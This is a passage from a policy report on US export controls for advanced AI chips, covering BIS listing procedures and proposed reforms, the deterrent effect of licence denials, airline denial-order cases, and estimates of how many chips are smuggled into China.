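Officials have good reason to want speed and secrecy. A warning gives a smuggler time to move the chips, and a detailed explanation can expose an informant. Judges also have little experience predicting what a company will do next. If a listing is mistaken, one company loses its business, whereas a missed diversion could, in the government's view, strengthen a foreign army.

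Critics can reply that a duty to give reasons makes officials examine their evidence. It also helps honest suppliers learn what conduct to avoid. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) observes that BIS is now emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, which makes this help more important. Foreign governments need reasons too. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the November 2026 rule gave no country-by-country evidence for its claim that five countries have a high risk of diversion. Malaysia or Brazil could reasonably ask for that evidence before helping to enforce the rule.

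It is harder to answer the critics' further argument that an agency does not have to explain its decision either to list a company or to leave it alone. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act also removes the usual way to ask a court to order an agency to act. Secrecy therefore protects corrupt or careless delays as well as legitimate investigations.

BIS could avoid much of the conflict by acting first and explaining afterwards. The US already does this when it designates foreign terrorist organisations. The State Department's designation takes effect on publication, and the organisation then has 30 days to challenge it in the appeals court in Washington. The government can show the judges classified evidence in private. The table applies the same approach to chip cases, with illustrative time limits.

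| Reform | How it helps against diversion | How it protects companies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate restriction that lapses after 90 days unless the committee votes to list the company | BIS can stop sales within days | A weak case ends by itself | A patient smuggler may wait |
| A deadline that starts when any department proposes a listing | Commerce cannot delay a vote by holding back the proposal | Suspicion does not drag on for years | Some votes will come too early |
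| An unclassified summary of the evidence within 30 days of a listing | Suppliers learn what to look for | A company can point out a mistaken identity | A careless summary may expose a source |
| A record of who closed each case and why, open to the inspector general | Blocked cases come to light | The record can also reveal a case that began for political reasons | More paperwork for investigators |
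| Court review of the evidence while the listing stays in force | Sales remain blocked during the lawsuit | A judge can test the facts | Lawsuits take up officials' time |

The record of closed cases would take little work, and it would have made the present dispute over Nvidia much easier to resolve. The unclassified summary would also add little work, because BIS already has to set out specific facts for the committee. Court review is the most ambitious of these reforms and would probably change the fewest decisions, though officials might prepare their cases more carefully if they expected a judge to read them.

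Deadlines work only if BIS has the staff to meet them. The agency cannot keep track of its overdue checks, so if Congress imposed a 30-day limit, officials might list companies on weak evidence or drop difficult cases. Congress would do better to fund more investigators and a modern case system before the deadlines take effect.

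## Whether the threat of refusal deters

Late and blocked decisions do harm beyond the individual case because other companies notice them. BIS cannot visit most of the sites that hold advanced chips, so it relies on companies choosing not to divert chips. They are more likely to choose this if they expect that diversion would lead to a refusal and that the refusal would hurt them.

### When diversion pays

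In the standard economic model of crime, which Gary Becker published in 1968, people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Applied to chips, diversion does not pay if

p × (F + L) > (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine, L is the value of the future supply the company would lose, and G is the gain from the diversion. The right-hand side multiplies G by the chance of escaping, on the assumption that the authorities confiscate the gain from anyone they catch.

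Suppose a diversion would bring in $10 million, the chance of getting caught is 10% and the fine is $2 million. The table compares a shell company that will close after the sale with a distributor whose future supply of American hardware is worth $200 million to it.

| | Shell company | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 90% × $10 million = $9 million | 90% × $10 million = $9 million |
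| Future supply at stake | Nothing | $200 million |
| Expected loss | 10% × $2 million = $0.2 million | 10% × $202 million = $20.2 million |
| Expected result of diverting | $8.8 million profit | $11.2 million loss |

The distributor and the shell company face the same fine and the same risk of getting caught, but only the distributor has reason to hold back. A chance of getting caught just under 5% would be enough to deter the distributor. To deter the shell company, BIS would have to catch more than 83% of such sales or impose a fine of more than $90 million, which a company without assets would never pay.

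The distributor loses the $200 million only if BIS cuts it off. If the distributor thinks there is a one-in-three chance of that after it gets caught, its expected loss falls to about $6.9 million, and diversion pays. Delay also weakens the threat, and BIS's investigations often take five years. A company that discounts future losses at 20% a year values a $202 million loss five years away at about $81 million today. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is about $8.1 million, which is less than the $9 million gain. A company might also doubt that a denial would last, since ZTE's seven-year denial ended after 89 days.

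The model treats a company as a single person, but a sales manager may collect a bonus for a diversion while the employer bears the loss of supply. Super Micro had a great deal to lose, yet prosecutors have charged one of its co-founders with diverting servers. The model also leaves out prison, which may be what the owner of a shell company fears most, if the owner is somewhere the police can make an arrest.

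### What a listing costs the listed company

The best estimate of L for companies on the Entity List comes from *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, economists at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. They compared the accounts of 149 Chinese companies on the list with those of similar companies not on it, from 2012 to 2024. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed after a listing and attributes the gap between the two changes to the listing.

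Over the five years after a listing, a company's revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, its total assets 36% lower and its employment 33% lower. The revenue loss grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure comes from companies that BIS listed before 2020. The economists found no significant effect on profit or solvency, so the typical company became smaller but stayed in business.

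This result is based on only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, those with usable accounts that included at least three years after the listing. The sample therefore leaves out companies that collapsed quickly, which understates the harm. But if owners moved business into new companies, which Albertson and colleagues could not see, the result would overstate the harm.

Even a very damaging listing deters a company only if the company can avoid it by behaving differently. BIS listed many Chinese companies for supplying the armed forces or building supercomputers, and a company whose main customer is the army cannot easily stop supplying it. The study therefore shows that refusal harms companies, which is necessary for deterrence, but not that any company changed its behaviour to avoid a listing.

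Listed companies can also look for other suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, uses a database of supplier relationships to compare Chinese companies on BIS's restricted-party lists with others. The listed companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied them. Before the Dutch government restricted exports, for example, Chinese chip makers bought more machines from the Dutch company ASML.

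The companies replaced their suppliers but still lost more than half their revenue, probably because the replacements were worse. Albertson and colleagues suggest that poorer components may have made the companies' products less attractive, and that customers may have avoided listed companies because they seemed risky.

Researchers disagree about whether being placed on the U.S. Entity List pushes companies to develop their own technology. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025), a difference-in-differences study of companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, found that those placed on the Entity List filed more patents and spent more on research. Other research has found fewer and weaker patents after a listing. If a company expects a good Chinese substitute within a few years, it has less to lose from being refused future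 supply, so the threat of refusal deters it less.

### How suppliers react

The evidence on suppliers is closer to what BIS needs to know, because it concerns companies that BIS has not punished. Crosignani and colleagues followed the share prices of 156 American suppliers through 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a list. Within 20 days of the announcement, the suppliers' shares had fallen 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion altogether.

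In a preliminary paper, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) also found that American suppliers' shares fell after listings, while those of Chinese companies further up the supply chain rose. Investors evidently expected American companies to obey and lose sales, and Chinese companies to gain some of those sales. Managers of American mutual funds reacted more broadly, selling shares in exporters to China in response to the controls, according to Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*.

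The New York Fed economists also compared affected suppliers with American exporters of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers were not listed. After a listing, the affected suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had *not* listed and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. They did not make up for this elsewhere within three years, and their revenue fell by 8.6%.

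One likely reason is that suppliers feared an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. Under the formula, even a small suspicion can be enough to deter a sale. Suppose a distributor would earn $1 million from an order and sees a 5% chance that the customer will divert the goods. If BIS catches 10% of diversions and cuts off the distributor each time, the distributor has a 0.5% chance of being cut off. Its expected loss is 0.5% of $202 million, or $1.01 million, which is slightly more than the expected profit. The distributor should therefore turn the customer away, even though the customer is 95% likely to be honest.

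This is an expensive kind of deterrence, but it is also possible that suppliers expected BIS to list their other Chinese customers next and left before they had to. The data cannot separate the two motives. For advanced chips, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, which fits deterrence better, though a single case is weak evidence.

### Do penalties change behaviour?

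The closest direct test of enforcement concerns financial sanctions, which the Treasury administers. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) analysed penalties against sanctions violators from 2003 to 2015 and found that American trade with sanctioned countries was lower after the Treasury imposed penalties. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson, 2024) found that other countries' trade with the sanctioned countries also fell, even when the penalised company came from neither of the two countries trading.

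That suggests companies learn from what happens to others. It also fits an earlier result on goods more like chips. In *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, Peterson found that when the United States imposed relevant sanctions on a country, other countries tended to export fewer dual-use goods to it.

Trade statistics are a poor measure of smuggling. Much of a drop in trade after penalties may have been lawful business that banks and exporters gave up out of caution. Diverted goods may also be recorded only as sales to the country they passed through. Penalties could therefore reduce recorded trade while diversion continues.

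BIS can put its effort into catching more violators or into punishing them harder. In the example of the shell company, doubling the fine to $4 million lowers the expected profit from $8.8 million to $8.6 million. Doubling the chance of getting caught to 20% lowers it to $7.6 million, because the company is also more likely to lose the gain.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) examined how much of their permitted water pollution 508 large American chemical plants discharged from 1995 to 2001, and how this varied with the likelihood and size of federal penalties. Where enforcement was strong, both reduced pollution, and likelihood had the greater effect. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either one was followed by more pollution. Earnhart and Friesen argue that a small threat can weaken a manager's wish to obey the law without providing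 a good financial reason to comply. They also note that some laboratory experiments have found the size of a penalty to matter more than its likelihood.

Reviews of research on corporate crime find less evidence that punishment alone deters companies. A 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues combined ten studies that compared companies at a single point in time and found that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies' offending, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that assesses crime research. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and it did so inconsistently, while combinations of measures worked consistently.

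NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* suggests that punishment may begin to deter only once its likelihood passes a threshold, although this idea comes largely from research on street crime. If it holds for chip diversion, the likelihood that BIS will punish a small trader may be below that threshold in most cases. BIS officials visit few sites, and a trader that closes within months has probably gone before they arrive. Chemical plants are much easier to police because they stay in one place and must report their own pollution every month.

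### Airlines under denial orders

BIS has enforced temporary denial orders against airlines for much longer than it has controlled advanced chips. The oldest still in force is against Mahan Air, a private Iranian airline. BIS issued it in March 2008, after finding that the airline had taken three Boeing 747s to Iran without permission and was trying to get three more. BIS has renewed the order more than 30 times, most recently in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

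Under the order, Mahan could no longer lawfully obtain American aircraft, engines, parts or repairs. It kept flying the three 747s anyway and acquired another American aircraft, an MD-82. It also obtained two Airbus A310s, which came under US rules because they had American engines and other American parts. In 2009 it helped carry American computer motherboards to Iran through the United Arab Emirates.

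A British court hearing a dispute over who owned the 747s ordered Mahan to ground them in the Netherlands. In January 2010, Mahan's chairman wrote to the court that the airline had 158,000 advance bookings on these aircraft and would rather pay damages than stop flying them. The court found Mahan in contempt the following month. Mahan had in effect compared F with G and chosen to keep G. It had little L to lose because it was already cut off from lawful American supply.

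The order had more effect on companies that did business elsewhere. The original order also named the Balli Group, a British company, which settled in 2010 for a $15 million penalty and five outside audits. Gatewick, Mahan's cargo booking agent in the Emirates, accepted a seven-year denial order in 2014, with five years suspended. Two of the three 747s eventually left Iran. But Mahan found new helpers, and BIS had to keep adding names to the order. In 2015 it added an Iraqi airline that was helping Mahan obtain more aircraft.

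The order did not stop Mahan from carrying controlled goods either. During an end-use check in May 2024, 16 years after issuing the order, BIS discovered that a Taiwanese company had sent electronic components to Russia through Iran on a Mahan aircraft, as Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Company Used Iranian Airline to Send Controlled Items to Russia* (2024) reports.

The Russian airlines' record is shorter but similar. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2025) extends an April 2022 order against Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline. BIS issued similar orders against other Russian airlines, including Azur Air and UTair. The Federal Register's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2024) allows parts and servicing only if BIS authorises them and they relate directly to flight safety.

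Aeroflot kept flying its aircraft after BIS denied its export privileges. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 19-Sep-2025* (2025) reports that BIS based its renewal of the denial order on flights into Russia and the airline's continued use of the aircraft on domestic routes. PolicyRisk's *US Slaps Ongoing Export Ban on Sanctioned Russian URAL Airlines* (2026) lists further renewals for Aeroflot and Azur Air in 2026. KPMG's *U.S. BIS renews temporary denial of export privileges for Russian airline* (2026) reports that BIS again cited continued operation when it renewed another Russian airline's order in March 2026.

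Nobody can separate the effect of these orders on the Russian airlines from that of the wider sanctions. Boeing and Airbus had already stopped supplying parts and support to Russia in March 2022, so the airlines would have had trouble with maintenance in any case. That August, Reuters reported that they had begun to strip some jets for parts to keep others flying. The orders may have added to the airlines' difficulties by warning foreign repair shops and fuel suppliers.

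These cases show that a denial order does not make a company comply if its government protects it and it already has the equipment. They are weaker evidence about deterrence in general. BIS issues such orders against companies that it believes have already broken the rules, so the threat of refusal has already failed to deter them. An airline in Turkey or Kazakhstan that declined to lend Mahan an aircraft because of the order would not appear in any notice.

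### The record in chip cases

In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice departments said they had an "extremely strong track record" against chip smugglers. The Justice Department says prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The two departments also said Commerce had raised penalties in export control cases to new highs, 18 times the level under the Biden administration.

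The departments did not explain how they calculated the eighteen-fold increase. It cannot refer to total penalties under the two administrations. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion, far more than BIS has imposed since January 2025. The departments may have compared particular years or typical penalties. No single penalty since January 2025 has set a record either, as Miller & Chevalier rank the one against Applied Materials as the second highest in BIS's history.

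The penalty figure also has little to do with smuggled AI chips. None of the three largest cases in Miller & Chevalier's review, against Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, involved such chips. BIS's penalties in the three cases total about $384 million, about two-thirds of it from Applied Materials. All three are established companies with customers and assets, like the distributor in the example, so a shell company can infer very little about its own risk from their fines.

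The count of defendants is more relevant, but it does not measure deterrence either. The number of cases depends on how many people divert chips and on what share of them investigators catch:

- *100 diversions, 10% caught:* 10 cases.
- *40 diversions, 25% caught:* 10 cases.
- *200 diversions, 5% caught:* 10 cases.

The number of cases is the same in the second situation, which would be a great success, as in the third, which would be a failure. More prosecutions could mean better detection, more smuggling or both. Successful deterrence would eventually reduce the number of cases, but so would the interference that CBS's sources describe. To tell these explanations apart, officials would need an estimate of how many chips are diverted.

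BIS could look for more direct evidence of deterrence in the premium that smugglers charge over the normal price of a server. The premium should rise if smuggling has become riskier, although a shortage of chips would raise it too. The November 2026 rule offers a better test, because it introduced a licence requirement in Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries but not in the Philippines. BIS could compare orders from newly founded companies in the five countries and in the Philippines before and after the rule. A fall in orders in the five countries would suggest deterrence, unless orders rose in the Philippines, which would suggest that the same buyers had moved there.

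### What carries over to advanced chips

The findings on suppliers probably apply best to server makers, large distributors and established cloud companies, which will need American technology for years and which BIS can identify. The suppliers in the New York Fed study were in a similar position, and they became cautious even about customers that BIS had not listed. The threat of refusal is likely to deter such companies even if BIS catches few diversions, provided it acts on those it catches.

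The evidence on replacement applies less well to AI chips. A listed company that needed ordinary electronics could often buy from another country, but nearly all leading AI chips come under US rules, and the main alternatives are Chinese chips. The shortage of substitutes raises L for a lawful buyer, since a refusal is harder to work around. It also raises G for a smuggler, because restricted buyers will pay more for chips they cannot get elsewhere.

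Chips also need less maintenance than aircraft and are easier to hide. An airliner needs regular servicing and certified parts, and foreign officials can see it when it lands, while a server can run for years in a locked building with few repairs. Refusing parts and service will therefore hurt data centres less than airlines, which have themselves coped with such refusals.

The threat of refusal may also encourage secrecy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American listings, and that China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. It suggests that the listings and chip controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, particularly any that use smuggled chips. If so, the threat of refusal lowers the chance of detection, the factor in deterrence to which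 small traders are most sensitive.

The threat also weakens if BIS stops carrying it out. Koren and Spicher argue that a list that stops growing loses its value, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. The 411-day halt in additions may have weakened the threat further by leading companies to believe that BIS would not list them whatever they did.

Shell companies remain the weak point, because the threat of losing future supply does not deter a company that does not want any. One remedy would be to give new buyers something to lose, such as a deposit that they get back if they pass an inspection. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $88 million to deter the $10 million diversion, and few honest start-ups could afford that. But if an inspection six months after delivery raised the chance to 50%, a deposit of just over $8 million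 would be enough.

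## How many chips still reach restricted buyers

Shell companies have little to fear from being denied a licence, and smugglers have used them to move a great many chips. Nobody can count these chips directly, so analysts estimate the number from court papers, customs data and journalists' interviews with sellers. Their central estimates are several hundred thousand chips by the end of 2025, but the true total could be less than half or more than double that.

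### Estimates of smuggled chips

The newest full estimate is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had physically moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. An H200 also counts as one, an older A100 as about a third, and a newer B200 as about 2.5. Epoch's median estimate of the actual number of chips is 466,000.

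Epoch estimated the number of chips reaching restricted buyers in two ways. For the first, it listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or went to smugglers in 2024 and 2025. The list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the Super Micro case accounts for half and Megaspeed for another 39%. Epoch then reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and divided the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light.

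That share is the weakest assumption. Epoch's median is 25% and its range 10–80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 130,000 of the H100-equivalents on the list really reached China:

- *80% has come to light:* 130,000 ÷ 0.8 = 162,500.
- *25% has come to light:* 130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000.
- *10% has come to light:* 130,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.3 million.

The second method estimates how many chips dealers sell. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly, and journalists can find the dealers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The two figures are reasonably close, but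 both rely on some of the same news reports.

The Megaspeed evidence has changed since Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. In late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If so, Epoch's list shrinks to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Its median would fall by less, because Epoch had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

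But two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told the news site The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be more than half of Epoch's total. It is unclear how many of these chips passed through Megaspeed, which denies smuggling.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower figure, a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents, of which 312,000 entered China in 2025. The median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, so a single indictment raised that year's estimate by 30%.

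The earlier benchmark comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

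C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only the cases it could document. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year.

| Estimate | Period | Smuggled into China | 90% range | Weakest assumption |
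|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | The share of smuggling that has come to light |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | That the CNAS figure for 2024 is about right |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | The number of dealers and how much each sells |
| C4ADS | 2023–2025 | Shipments worth $13.4 million | None | None about hidden trade; it counts only documented shipments |

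The agreement between the first three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Chips bought through a gap, and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also get computing power without smuggling. Some reportedly bought chips through foreign subsidiaries while exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. The only public figure for these purchases is a guess by one person who spoke to the *South China Morning Post*. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) gives it as hundreds of thousands of chips in the headline and hundreds of thousands of servers in the text. At eight chips per server, these differ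 by a factor of eight, so the figure is of little use.

Chinese-owned companies can also buy chips inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies two such Nvidia customers in California. Their purchases involve no export if the chips stay there.

Renting is probably the largest channel. The table shows ChinaTalk's breakdown of the computing power available to Chinese companies, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total.

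| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully for use in China | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

The last row includes data centres that Chinese companies built abroad, so it should already contain much of what they bought through the ownership gap. Adding those purchases would count them twice.

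Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's computing power, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate. The estimates differ mostly because Epoch leaves out chips located abroad.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the customer in China only has to send instructions and collect the results. ChinaTalk doubts that this would work, on the grounds that signals take too long to travel, but this objection seems mistaken. Rented chips can therefore replace smuggled ones for many purposes. The November 2026 licence requirement for large rentals may push some of these customers towards smugglers.

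### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Criminal cases give a lower bound, since prosecutors charge only schemes they have discovered. The table covers the largest American cases of 2025 and 2026 for which Epoch gives chip counts.

| Case | Value | Chips | Route | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | About 80,000 by Epoch's estimate, half of them B200s | A front company in Southeast Asia, then brokers | Charges of March 2026; unproven allegations |
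| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempts | H100s and H200s; 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | Out of the United States under false papers | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars | About 1,600 H100s | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Charges of August 2025; allegations |
| Property company in Tampa, Florida | About $3.9 million in payments from China | 400 A100s; officers stopped later shipments of newer chips | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges of November 2025; allegations |

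Only the Hao Global figure of 1,776 chips rests on guilty pleas, and it is about 0.4% of Epoch's median. The Super Micro case is far larger but less definite. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the front company could not have stored or used most of what it bought, and that brokers sent most of the servers to China.

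According to Grunewald, the front company was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A supplier that asked where the servers would run should have noticed the problem. BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company at some point, long before the indictment became public.

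Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch attributes about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million to this case, more than to any of the American cases except Super Micro.

Smugglers in the Super Micro case got past inspections by using dummy equipment and false identities, according to prosecutors. A holder can also show inspectors real equipment and move it after the visit. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to check the installation, yet Epoch counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. In the Megaspeed case, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

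### Prices, trade figures and Nvidia's admission

Restricted chips cost more in China than elsewhere. Epoch estimates that they resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal that journalists described, chips originally priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. These markups do not measure how many chips smugglers sell.

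Customs data give a better idea of the volume. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have much less reason to lie to Chinese customs than to Malaysian customs, since China does not enforce American rules.

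The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 100,000 advanced chips if it consisted entirely of such chips at the average price in Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case. But such gaps also occur in honest trade. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers behind the gap may also have contained no restricted chips.

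Trade moved towards Malaysia shortly after the arrests in Singapore. In March 2025, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were 366% higher than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Some of these chips may have been on their way to China. But Malaysia was also building many data centres, and buyers were hurrying to order before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May.

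Malaysian customs has since stopped some shipments. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), that had been declared as computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October. If each of the 72 servers held eight chips, the seizure in June stopped 576 chips, or 0.2% of the 280,000 that Epoch estimates were smuggled in 2025.

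Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in Chinese AI models. This suggests that the developers used Blackwell chips, but not that the chips were in China, because the developers could have rented them lawfully abroad.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*,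 2026). In his written testimony, he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Huang's admission is persuasive because he made it under oath and it went against Nvidia's earlier position. It effectively settles whether smuggling happens, but his reported remarks included no estimate of its size.

### The parallel with Russia

Economists have measured the rerouting of trade much better for Russia, which faced broad export controls from February 2022. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023) that as direct exports to Russia collapsed, Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose, particularly in sanctioned goods.

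*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts, found that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", such as the electronics in missiles and drones, were only about 10% lower by value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of critical components were about 29% lower.

But import value overstates quantity when prices rise. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries. If all of Russia's suppliers had raised their prices that much, an import bill 10% below the old level would have bought only about half the old quantity (0.90 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods and suppliers.

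Advanced chips should be easier to control than these goods. Many battlefield goods are cheap parts that several companies make and thousands of dealers stock. One company designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes most of them, and each chip has a serial number. A Russian missile factory can also use small, mixed lots of parts, while a developer training a large model wants thousands of matching chips in one place.

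Other differences favour smugglers. A server with eight advanced chips can be worth over $300,000 and fits on a pallet, so a few flights can carry as much value as many lorryloads of ordinary electronics. China also has far more money than Russia and much closer ties to the Asian factories that assemble servers. The Russian studies are therefore good evidence that traders find new routes within months and that buyers pay the extra cost, but the 10% figure does not apply to chips.

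### Smuggling compared with free purchase

Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought chips openly, and probably many more than are now smuggled, so even a large number of smuggled chips does not show that licence denial has failed. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and some smaller restricted markets had provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue.

ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Assuming Chinese companies would have bought 15% of these if they had been free to, they would have bought 3 million. The 15% is lower than China's share of Nvidia's sales because the world total also includes chips that companies such as Google make mainly for themselves.

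| | H100-equivalents | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without controls (assumed) | 3,000,000 | |
| Actual lawful purchases | 460,000 | |
| Shortfall | 2,540,000 | 100% |
| Smuggled, low end of Epoch's range | 290,000 | 11% |
| Smuggled, Epoch's median | 660,000 | 26% |
| Smuggled, high end of Epoch's range | 1,600,000 | 63% |
| Epoch's median plus chips used remotely | 1,686,000 | 66% |

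On these figures, smugglers replaced about a quarter of what the controls kept out. The share rises to 43% if Chinese companies would have bought only 10% of the world's chips without the controls, and falls to 19% if they would have bought 20%. The calculation does not work for 2026, because the Chinese government has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026.

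The chips that got through cost more. At twice the normal price, a buyer's budget buys half as many chips, and at 1.5 times it buys two-thirds as many. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, though ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. Many dealers sold only dozens of chips a month, and one said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer who needs 10,000 matching chips would have to combine dozens of orders that size or deal with a much larger smuggler.

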